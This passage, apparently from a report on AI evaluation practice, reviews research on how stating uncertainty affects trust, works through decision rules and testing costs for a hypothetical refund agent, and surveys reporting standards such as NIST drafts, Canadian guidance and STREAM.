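The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in a report on science communication that people generally dislike uncertainty and may see it as a sign of poor science. When Johnson and Slovic studied reactions to uncertain risk estimates, some people thought an agency was more honest for admitting uncertainty but still doubted its competence. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* cites researchers who argue that communicating uncertainty may "do more harm than good".

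Competitors can also gain by sounding surer. If one vendor says "98% accurate" and another says "between 95% and 99%, on a test we wrote ourselves", the second is more honest but may lose the sale.

People with a stake in the outcome can use any admitted doubt to delay action. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) note that some groups exploited scientific uncertainty this way in the debates over tobacco and climate change. An AI developer whose model was found dangerous could likewise quote the evaluators' caveats as a reason to wait for more tests. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports that uncertainty-based framing by the main US public health agency raised doubt and lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated.

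### Ranges and vague warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an official figure for unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the figure, a second also saw a range, and a third also read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

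| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague warning lowered trust in the number by one point, while the range lowered it by only 0.21, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, the range had a small but significant effect on trust in the number (0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the warning). The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article, where a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around an unemployment rate of 3.9% did not significantly change trust in the figure or the statisticians. The readers who chose to take part were mostly men with university degrees.

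In the third experiment, an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the numbers hardly changed when the range followed the estimate, but fell by about half a point when the range replaced it. This is another reason to print the refund agent's 98% beside its interval.

As van der Bles and colleagues accept, someone who assumed a figure was exact should trust it less after learning that it isn't. The experiments measured how much trust fell but didn't test whether the fall was excessive, so even the full-point drop does not prove that readers dismissed the number. But the vague warning gave them no way to judge how much less to trust it.

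### Wide and narrow ranges

The second experiment varied the amount of uncertainty. Some groups read that 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the UK, with a range of 71,000, half that or twice that on either side. Others read that the figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. The size of the uncertainty did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was, although the result was close to the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.055). People trusted the number slightly more with the smallest uncertainty than with the middle one (4.06 against 3.75), but trust with the largest did not differ significantly from either.

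A calibrated evaluator tries to make each range as wide as the evidence requires. But if readers notice that there is a range and not how wide it is, an evaluator who reports a range half as wide as it should be won't lose their trust, and may even gain a little. Readers might consider the refund agent's interval from 200 cases (95.0% to 99.2%) and the one from 20,000 (97.8% to 98.2%) equally uncertain.

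The experiment may make readers look less attentive than they are. Each person saw only one range, so they had nothing to compare it with. Even the widest range stayed within 10% of the estimate, and many people may have sensibly decided that the figure was accurate enough.

Van der Bles and colleagues conclude that communicators need to put the degree of uncertainty in context. For a retailer with 10,000 refund requests a month, the wide interval means 80 to 500 badly handled requests, and the narrow one 180 to 220. These counts make the difference easier to see, but the experiments did not test whether presenting it this way makes readers respond to it.

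### Larger samples and pooled results

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and did not significantly change trust in the people who produced it. A vague warning lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12. The effects on trust in the number varied little between countries, except that the range lowered it more in South Korea.

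A second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, included forecasts of the next week's deaths as well as estimates of current deaths. People trusted the forecasts no less than the estimates, which is encouraging for evaluators whose readers want to know how a product will perform. Showing a range did not significantly lower trust either. But people who saw a range did not think the number was more uncertain than people who saw no range did, so ranges may preserve trust partly because readers overlook them.

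*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined results from 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. Reporting disagreement among experts did not affect credibility, but it worsened attitudes towards the subject of the message by 0.12 standard deviations. Reporting technical limits, such as measurement error, also left credibility unchanged and worsened attitudes by 0.15, though that figure comes from only three studies. All of these effects are small. With a difference of 0.15, a randomly chosen reader who saw the uncertainty would have a less favourable attitude than one who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

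Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies, 23 of which had found no significant effect, and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), 18 of the 28 experiments compared an uncertain text with a supposedly neutral one that also contained words such as "about" or "maybe", which could hide a real effect. The result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws of this kind, although that is a small number of studies.

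The lack of real sources is harder to correct for. Twenty-seven of the 28 experiments used invented texts, and 15 did not specify who was communicating. An invented institute has no reputation, but a retailer reading a real evaluation may have bought from the vendor before or know that the evaluator works for a competitor. The studies are also hard to compare because they use different measures. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies.

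### Readers who already have an opinion

An average effect near zero can result from opposite reactions that cancel out. In the first of the 2025 experiments by Dries and colleagues, 601 Americans rated how safe they thought Covid-19 vaccines were, then read a statement from an unnamed scientific institute that the vaccines were, or were not, linked to a type of facial paralysis. Some versions added that the finding was uncertain because of missing data. A second experiment, with 1,001 people, used statements that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent.

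When a finding was reported with uncertainty, people who already agreed with it trusted it less, and people who disagreed with it trusted it more. In the hurricane experiment, this happened whichever finding people read, so the effect was not limited to one side of the climate debate. Trust depended strongly on whether the finding matched people's beliefs when the uncertainty was left out, but hardly at all when it was included.

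Van der Bles and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern with migration statistics and found none. People's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. Dries and colleagues suggest that the earlier messages may not have been controversial enough. A count of migrants does not contradict anyone's view of whether migration is good, whereas a statement that vaccines are safe contradicts the view of someone who thinks they are dangerous.

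If the pattern extends to AI, admitting uncertainty in a favourable report on the refund agent would make the executive who wants to buy it trust the report somewhat less, and the finance director who opposes it trust the report somewhat more. Caveats may therefore matter most to the readers who are hardest to persuade. An evaluator who hears only from the executive could wrongly conclude that admitting uncertainty harms trust in general.

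### Saying that the evidence is weak

Most of the serious doubts about the refund agent, such as who wrote and graded the cases, cannot be expressed as a numerical range. The most relevant research is therefore on how people react when they learn that the evidence behind a number is poor.

In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022), 6,489 people in the UK read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for Covid-19 would die. In the last of three experiments, adding that the evidence was low-quality reduced trust in the information by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with saying nothing about quality. It also reduced people's willingness to use the figure in their own decisions, or to have the government use it, by 0.28. Saying the quality was high had no significant effect on either. Giving a reason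 for the rating, such as a lack of data, made no significant difference.

A third message stated that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low". In the second experiment, this message reduced trust by 0.36 standard deviations and intended use by 0.33, about as much as the "low" rating did in the third experiment. Readers apparently treated unknown quality as poor quality. People should rely less on evidence they know to be weak, so this reaction looks more like dismissal than the reaction to the "low" rating does.

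Schneider and colleagues suggest that people may assume scientific-sounding information is good unless told otherwise. If so, readers will treat a vendor's test as high quality when the vendor says nothing about its quality, and trust it less when the vendor admits that nobody has checked the grader. The researchers add that silence might look suspicious where readers expect a rating. An evaluator that always reports evidence quality could build that expectation among its own clients, but it can't do much about competitors who report to other buyers.

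### Trusting the evaluator but not using the result

When a report states its uncertainty, people can still trust it but be less inclined to act on its result. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes trials in Norway and the United States in which people read about research on wearing glasses to protect against Covid-19. Stating the uncertainty or the margin of error made them less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge. In Norway, adding the margin of error to a plain-language summary also reduced trust in the information, but in the United States the reduction was much smaller and not significant. Being less inclined to act makes sense if people now think the benefit is less certain.

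In the hurricane experiment, people who doubted that extreme weather had increased had more trust in a report that hurricanes had increased when it admitted uncertainty. But participants were less likely to believe in the increase when they read that version, whatever their earlier beliefs. Dries and colleagues advise caution about this second result, because some participants may have mistaken the question about belief for a check that they had read the text.

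If the result is right, it complicates the advice to win over sceptics by admitting doubt. An evaluator might tell a sceptical executive that a model can probably help criminals break into computers, and add several caveats. The executive may trust the evaluator more because of the caveats and still release the model without safeguards. In a survey of trust, this would count as a success. Evaluators who want to know whether their caveats make readers dismiss a result should look at what those readers decide.

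### Rivals and opponents

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial of vaccine announcements, found that sounding certain can help at first but can do damage later if the certainty was unwarranted. The uncertain announcement included both a range and an explanation, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented health authority's statement that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. When new evidence overturned that finding, having communicated uncertainty at the start protected the authority against a loss of trust.

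A single large wrong payment by the refund agent would contradict a vendor who had promised "no serious errors", but not an evaluator who had said that the test could not rule out an error rate of up to 1.5%. The evaluator benefits from this honesty only if the error happens soon enough. At a rate of one error in 100,000 requests, a retailer with 10,000 requests a month would wait ten months on average for the first error, and the vendor would already have made the sale. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) advises communicators to consider long-term outcomes because they may differ from short-term ones. Most experiments that measure trust straight after a single reading cannot detect such a difference.

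An evaluator cannot stop an interested party from quoting its caveats, but it can say which conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. If the agent had passed only 180 of 200 cases, the interval for its true pass rate would run from 85.1% to 93.4%, entirely below the 96% that the retailer requires. The vendor could correctly say that the true rate is uncertain, but sampling uncertainty would not be a reason to wait for more tests. The vendor would have to argue that the test was unfair, which is a more specific claim and easier to check.

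It may also help if evaluators agree on what is uncertain. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes research on how people judge sources that discuss whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease. People found the sources less credible when half the experts said there was a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. A vendor and an outside evaluator who disagree about the refund agent could start by publishing a joint list of what neither of them knows.

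### From public statistics to AI evaluations

None of the experiments described in this section used a result about an AI system. The experiments on over-trust did, but they varied the stated accuracy, not the range around it or the quality of the evidence behind it. We therefore mostly have to infer how buyers react to an uncertain AI evaluation from experiments on unemployment figures, pandemic statistics and climate research.

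The finding that vague warnings reduce trust more than ranges do is the most likely to hold for professional buyers, because it appeared across several topics and in a large international sample. These buyers may pay more attention to the width of a range than members of the public did, since they often compare several products and can ask what a number means. Buyers may also disagree about the same report, with an engineer finding it overconfident and an executive finding it too hesitant. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026), a study of reactions to journalism about brain imaging, suggests that knowledgeable readers' trust may depend on whether scientists express as much uncertainty as those readers tolerate.

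### Caveats that inform nobody

Evaluators can also admit uncertainty in words that few readers will notice, such as "approximately 98%". When van der Bles and colleagues changed "116,000" to "an estimated 116,000", people did not think the number was any more uncertain. The word "around" had no more effect in their migration experiment.

People do notice a more explicit warning, such as "there is some uncertainty about this result", and trust the number less, but they still don't know whether the true figure might be 97% or 70%. Kerr and colleagues therefore advise communicators who have a range not to replace it with a general statement like this.

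"Test results may not reflect real-world performance" is true of every evaluation, even a year of trials with real customers, so it does not help a buyer tell a good evaluation from a bad one. "A language model played all the customers" is more useful because it describes a specific limitation, which the vendor would have to stop reporting after the first trial with real customers. The evaluator could add that another retail agent dropped from 60% to 39% on some tasks when people replaced simulated customers. That figure may not apply to the refund agent, but it shows the retailer how large the problem can be and why a trial with its own customers would be worth paying for.

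## How should a decision maker act on an uncertain result?

The retailer still has to decide whether to let the refund agent pay customers, however carefully the evaluator reports the agent's result. Ranges and probabilities can seem to make this decision harder than a simple pass or fail would.

### The case for pass or fail

Setting limits in advance suits regulators, because a regulator either licenses a product or doesn't, and an official can check whether a score exceeds 95% without judging anyone's reasoning. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two further reasons. Companies are more likely to act on a result that has a fixed consequence, and they cannot decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

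Probabilities also give people more to bargain over. If a regulator requires 90% confidence and a developer calculates 88%, the developer can look for a prior or an expert estimate that adds two points. In a talk, the software safety researcher Strigini (2023) asked whether leaving out doubts about risk estimates might benefit society, because it "avoids some forms of corruption of the process".

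These are good reasons to fix the rule before the test, but they don't justify ignoring uncertainty. A threshold on the score alone can be manipulated too, because small tests are easier to pass by luck. An agent with a true pass rate of 94% has about a 42% chance of scoring at least 96% on 50 cases, but only about a 3% chance on 500.

### A threshold on confidence

The rule can instead set a limit that the confidence interval must meet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for rapid influenza tests. One way for a manufacturer to comply is to show at least 80% agreement with an accepted reference method on positive samples, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above a set minimum. The FDA (2017) requires manufacturers to meet the criteria for every type of specimen they claim the test works on, and to check the test each year against a new panel of viruses. An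 AI regulator could similarly require results for each type of request and retesting after each model update.

Engineers have standard terms for such rules. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international organisation for legal metrology, distinguishes the limit on a product's true value from the limit on its measured value. The gap between them is called a guard band. A wider guard band lets through fewer bad products but rejects more good ones. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's accreditation body, explains why comparing the measured value with the requirement is not a valid decision rule on its own.

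Suppose the retailer requires a true pass rate of at least 96%, and accepts the agent only if the lower end of its Wilson interval reaches that figure. With 200 cases, the agent needs 198 passes, or 99%, so its 196 passes are not enough. With 500 cases, it needs 489 passes, or 97.8%. The decision is still yes or no, and an official can check it with one line of code. But the vendor now benefits from running a larger test.

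A rule can also have more than two outcomes. Koessler and colleagues describe the UK nuclear industry's limits on the yearly risk of death that one plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The retailer's middle option could be a limited release.

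A fixed threshold still gives companies a reason to produce favourable estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to split a risk into steps and ask different outside assessors to estimate each one. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to skew the overall risk estimate.

### Working out whether release pays

The retailer can use costs to choose the threshold for serious errors. Suppose each request that the agent handles saves €2, after allowing for ordinary mistakes, and each serious error costs €500. Releasing the agent then breaks even at a serious-error rate of 2/500, or 0.4%.

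The retailer doesn't know the true rate, but it can calculate an expected rate by updating a prior with the test result. After *n* cases without a serious error, the expected rate is 1/(*n* + 2) with a uniform prior and 1/(2*n* + 2) with a Jeffreys prior. Multiplying the expected rate by €500 gives the expected cost of errors per request.

| Clean cases | Prior | Expected error rate | Expected cost per request | Does full release pay? |
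|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Uniform | 0.50% | €2.48 | No |
| 500 | Uniform | 0.20% | €1.00 | Yes |
| 200 | Jeffreys | 0.25% | €1.24 | Yes |

After 200 clean cases, a retailer with 10,000 requests a month should expect to lose about €4,800 a month under a uniform prior, but gain about €7,600 under a Jeffreys prior. A vendor who reported only the Jeffreys estimate of €1.24 in expected error costs per request could reverse the decision without changing the evidence. The report must state its prior, and ideally the retailer and vendor would agree on one before the test.

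A retailer could also go wrong by asking only whether release would probably pay. With the uniform prior and 200 clean cases, there is about a 55% chance that the true error rate is below the break-even rate of 0.4%, yet release loses money on average. The retailer can gain at most €2 per request, but it would lose €5.50 per request at an error rate of 1.5%, which the test only just rules out.

### When more testing is worth its cost

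More testing has value only if it could change the decision. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes an upper limit on that value, called the expected value of perfect information. This is how much better the decision maker would do on average if they learned the truth before deciding. If the next piece of evidence would cost more than that, it is time to stop testing.

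With the uniform prior and 200 clean cases, the retailer would keep the agent switched off and gain nothing. If it knew the true error rate, it would release the agent whenever the rate was below 0.4%, for an average gain of about €0.63 per request. That is about €6,300 for each month of use, and no further test can be worth more than this.

A real test is worth less. The agent has about a 40% chance of handling another 300 cases without a serious error, and release would then gain about €1.00 per request. With one serious error, release would almost exactly break even, and more errors would rule it out. The 300-case test is therefore worth about €0.40 per request, or €4,000 a month. If the cases cost €10 each to write and check, the test would pay for itself within a month. Another 49 cases without a serious error would be enough to justify release, but a 49-case test is worth only about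 €60 a month because release would then barely do better than break even.

Evaluators also often stop testing because the estimate has become precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK's AI Security Institute that can stop testing once a credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points, or once further runs barely narrow it. Across nine trial settings, stopping early cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average.

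A narrow interval may still be too wide to settle the decision. The refund agent's credible interval for serious errors, 0% to 1.5%, is narrower than five percentage points but includes the break-even rate. An agent with ten serious errors in 200 cases would have a wider interval, 2.7% to 9.0%, but further testing would be unnecessary because every rate in it is far too high. Pilditch partly addresses the problem with narrow intervals by treating the interval as five times wider when the measured success rate is below 1%, which gives testers more chance of seeing a rare success. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so this safeguard had to be checked in a separate analysis.

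These figures leave out the 20% chance, by the retailer's estimate, that the test doesn't resemble real use. With that chance included, even 500 clean cases justify release only if the error rate in real use would be below about 1.2% if the test is unrepresentative. Unlimited clean cases from the same source would raise that limit only to 2%.

### Buying evidence with a limited release

The retailer can reduce that doubt by letting the agent handle some real requests. If it releases the agent for 300 requests after the original 200 clean cases, it should expect to lose about €143. That is much less than the €3,000 for 300 more test cases, and the requests come from its own customers. But the retailer has to check every payment, because it would otherwise count unnoticed errors as successes. If staff check each payment before the money leaves, they can prevent the losses, but the agent will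 save them little or no time during the trial.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how quickly such a release can grow, using self-driving vehicles as their main example. They start from an assessor's confidence that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Using the least favourable prior that fits this belief, they work out how much more the system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. They call this amount of operation the confidence horizon.

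Suppose the refund agent has a payment limit that might rule out serious errors altogether. The table applies their results to the agent's 200 clean cases, where the requirement is at least 95% confidence that the next batch will contain no serious error.

| Confidence before the test that serious errors are impossible | Size of the next batch |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 requests |
| 82% | 200 requests |
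| 92% | 1,000 requests |
| 95% | 20,000 requests |

In the last row, nearly all the confidence comes from the belief held before the test, so a retailer who relies on that confidence is mainly trusting whoever assessed the payment limit.

The faster a deployment grows, the less time a safe record covers. Suppose past operation supports five times as much future operation. With a fixed fleet, one safe year justifies another five. If the company adds vehicles at a constant rate, that year justifies only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. When Bishop and colleagues modelled a fourfold increase in production after five years, the period covered fell from 7.2 years to 4.5. Software can spread much faster than vehicles. A trial of 1,000 refund requests that supported another 5,000 would cover only two weeks of the retailer's full traffic.

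After a model update, a decision maker has to judge whether the earlier record still counts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of the method that carry over evidence of safe operation from before a change, for example by assuming the change was an improvement. AI vendors would need evidence for that assumption, since a new model can be better on average but worse at refunds.

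### Harm that nobody can undo

Average cost is a sensible guide for the retailer because it handles thousands of requests, can afford each error and pays for its own mistakes. If releasing a model would bring €20 million in benefits but carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing €1 billion, the expected loss is €10 million, so release is worthwhile on average. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is €30 million, which exceeds the benefits. There may be no test that can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and a company that can't pay €1 billion would leave other people with most of the loss. Some harms, such as mass deaths, also have no agreed price and cannot be reversed.

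Doubt about the safety argument accounted for most of the expected errors in the retailer's safety case, and it matters even more here. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers an assessor who is 99% confident that an aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight. If the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000 when the assessor is wrong, the overall bound is about 1 in 100,000, and lowering the claim to one in a trillion would hardly change it. Safe operation lowers the bound slowly. Someone who is 80% confident of a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free uses before the bound falls to 1 in 10,000.

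A second line of argument can help more. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% confident that a risk is 1 in 10 million, but the risk is 1 in 100 if that claim is wrong, so the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. Strigini suggests looking for a weaker backup claim, such as a risk of 1 in 10,000, that would hold even if the main claim failed. If the assessor is 90% confident in the backup, the overall risk falls to about 1 in 9,000.

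People who reject averages for severe harm have proposed other rules, such as choosing the action with the least bad worst case. Taken literally, this rule would keep almost every product off the market. The refund agent, for example, could conceivably make a serious error on every request. Refusing to release a useful medical system also has a bad worst case. The rule becomes usable if it is limited to error rates that the evidence has not ruled out, but it is then a threshold on confidence, and someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be. If the retailer requires the 95% upper bound to be below 0.4%, it needs about 750 clean cases, three times as many as the average-cost rule requires with a uniform prior.

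Another rule is the precautionary principle. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), its weaker form permits governments to restrict an activity but does not require them to. A stronger form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The paper defends the stronger form for AI with a judge's argument, from a dissent in a case about nuclear tests, that the party creating a threat may hold most of the information about it. Neither form specifies how much evidence would be enough.

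*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments decide how much harm is tolerable and that developers demonstrate safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers commit to not deploying future systems until a safety case has passed internal review. Because internal review leaves a company judging its own safety case, the paper also recommends sharing safety cases with governments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

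Putting the burden of proof on developers is still the best of these starting points for severe harm, because it gives the people with the most information a reason to share it. This approach needs a stated confidence threshold, or reviewers will decide for themselves what counts as proof. It also needs a margin for uncertainty that nobody can measure. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for such a margin, to cover problems like weak elicitation and safeguards that users get around.

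### Confidence in an action

The calculations so far attach confidence to claims about the agent, and the retailer then works out what to do. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose attaching confidence to the action itself. They write Conf(*D* | *E*) for the confidence that the evidence *E* warrants a decision *D*, such as releasing a model. An organisation acts only if this confidence exceeds a threshold *τ*(*D*), which it sets in advance and makes higher when mistakes would be more serious.

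Srivastava and Sah's main example is two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system, with the same measured accuracy of 94%. One introduced the system in a randomised rollout, records when doctors overrule it and keeps data that outsiders can check. The other has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only the first hospital can justify continuing to use the system. They also treat evidence as weakening over time, so confidence falls unless somebody renews the evidence.

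The example is convincing, but it doesn't require confidence in actions. The hospitals could report different confidence in the claim that the system improves diagnosis and reach the same conclusions. For the refund agent, confidence in the action is less useful than confidence in the error rate. If a second retailer caps refunds so that a serious error costs €50, then with the same 200 clean cases and uniform prior, its expected cost is €0.25 per request, so releasing the agent is worthwhile. An evaluator can give both retailers the same probabilities for the error rate, but would need to know each buyer's costs to report confidence in "release". A reader also couldn't tell whether low confidence in "release" reflects weak evidence or expensive errors.

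The proposal also has trouble with calibration. Srivastava and Sah write that their confidence is "not a probability about the world", but they require it to be calibrated, so someone has to decide whether each decision was correct. A well-supported release can still turn out badly through bad luck. If such a release counts as incorrect, the confidence is a forecast about the world. If it doesn't, someone has to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and calibration only measures agreement with that judge.

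Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework against the results of real decisions, that it has no rule for combining different kinds of evidence, and that it does not address people manipulating the evidence. Its most practical idea is to decide whether a system may operate separately from whether to keep paying for it. The refund agent might make very few serious errors and still not be worth paying for if customers call back so often that it saves no staff time.

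### Who chooses the threshold

It seems natural for evaluators to report the evidence and for the people accountable for the consequences to choose the threshold. OIML describes the choice of limits as a business or policy decision. Srivastava and Sah assign this choice to boards or committees, separate from both the teams that produce the evidence and those that check it. The retailer's executive knows what a wrong payment costs and will have to explain the losses, while the evaluator may not know the retailer's finances or how much risk it is willing to take.

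The objection is that evaluators have already made value judgements by the time they report. They decided how large a wrong payment had to be to count as serious, which prior to use and when to stop testing. Pilditch's factor of five reflects a judgement that missing a rare ability is worse than paying for extra runs. Ziosi and colleagues point out that planning choices determine which harms get attention and what counts as success. A decision maker who sees only the final probability accepts these choices without knowing it.

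Evaluators can show the result for several priors or several definitions of a serious error, so that the executive can later choose a different one. The executive can't get results from a test that the evaluator never ran, so the two need to talk before testing starts. Having a say in these choices doesn't give the executive a reason to adjust the evidence. The evaluator still estimates the chance of losing money, and the executive decides whether a chance of, say, 10% is acceptable.

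A company's executives are the wrong people to decide alone when the harm would fall on outsiders. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, although companies know more about what their models can do and governments know more about possible attackers. Regulators also lack a settled standard. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

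The retailer's executive can at least write down the threshold, the prior and the definition of a serious error before the vendor runs the test. If the agent misses the threshold and the executive releases it anyway, colleagues can see that the standard changed and ask why.

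## What do reporting standards require, and do published reports comply?

The retailer's executive can apply a threshold only to results the vendor discloses, and the brochure has one line of results. Governments and researchers have published several standards for what an evaluation report should contain. Most are voluntary, so a vendor can ignore them without penalty, although deceptive advertising law still applies, as it did to Workado.

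### Government guidance on uncertainty and limits

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, written mainly for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends giving a confidence interval or standard error with each score. The draft also advises evaluators not to apply a result beyond what the test was meant to cover, a practice NIST calls "Report Qualified Claims". A vendor that followed this advice would replace "98% accurate" with something like "handled 98% of 200 requests that our own staff wrote".

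The draft acknowledges that the statistics may leave out some causes of variation, such as prompt format. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) welcomes this warning but calls for further qualifications. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to act alone, so the comment asks evaluators to specify which of these uses a claim covers. That would help the retailer, which mainly needs to know whether the agent can pay customers without a human check.

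The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly feed into insurance, certification and regulation, and asks NIST to acknowledge the non-technical people who use the results. The request is fair, because a guide can get technical staff to report an interval without helping executives understand it.

NIST does not appear to have finished the guide. When the international network of AI institutes published its own advice in July 2026, it still cited the January draft, and NIST's news list in early December mentioned no final version. The responsible centre has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its role as developing guidelines and helping industry to write voluntary standards. In November, the centre released another draft, this time on uplift studies, and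 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, is firmer about confidence intervals and proposes them for almost all evaluations. It also asks evaluators to disclose whether a language model graded the answers, to what extent people checked the grades, and how the evaluator is related to the developer. A vendor that wrote the test of its own product would therefore have to disclose that. The guidance links to a report template from the US centre, but warns that templates must stay flexible.

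One of ISED's examples could mislead readers. It compares scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 and suggests that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better. Overlap alone doesn't establish this, so readers need to know how to interpret the intervals, in addition to seeing them.

The July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is less help with such questions because it doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes evaluations of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Its most useful advice for reporting is to record every change to the prompts or scoring rules, along with the reason for the change and its effect on the results. A reader could use that record to see whether the refund vendor had adjusted its marking rule until the agent passed.

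NIST's August 2026 draft, NIST AI 200-2, covers how to design a suitable test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's "TEVV-Athlon" (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation) as a four-stage method by which organisations build their own assessments. NIST (2026) intends the method to suit many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents. The retailer could use it to build a trial around its own refund policy.

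Tailored tests make vendors harder to compare, but they reduce the danger of Goodhart's law, which Corporate Compliance Insights highlights in its commentary on the draft. The law says that a measure can stop being useful once people make it a target. If every retailer used the same 200 refund requests, vendors would build agents to do well on those 200.

### What would have changed the conclusion?

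*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more detailed reporting standard, with 28 criteria in six categories. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model has abilities useful for making chemical or biological weapons. The team, which included staff of the evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio, revised its drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

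| Category | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability tested, who might misuse it and how, which scores would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how graders worked, and how far they agreed |
| Elicitation | The model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and budgets |
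| Model performance | Typical or maximum scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

Developers earn credit only for information in the report itself. If a benchmark's creators measured how well experts do on it, a developer that uses the benchmark still has to include the experts' scores in its report.

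Some of these details could change a reader's conclusion. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and is scored on the best of five attempts. In another example, human experts average 62%. If both sets of figures came from the same test, a developer could make the model look clearly weaker than the experts by reporting only the first score, even though its highest score is about level with theirs.

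The criterion on ruling abilities in or out connects a test score to a decision. In its example, a fictional developer uses a multiple-choice test of laboratory problem-solving, on which people with at most an undergraduate science education score 60%. The developer treats a lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. It treats a score of 60% or more as only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and runs further tests. The criterion also requires developers to report whether they chose the threshold before or after running the test.

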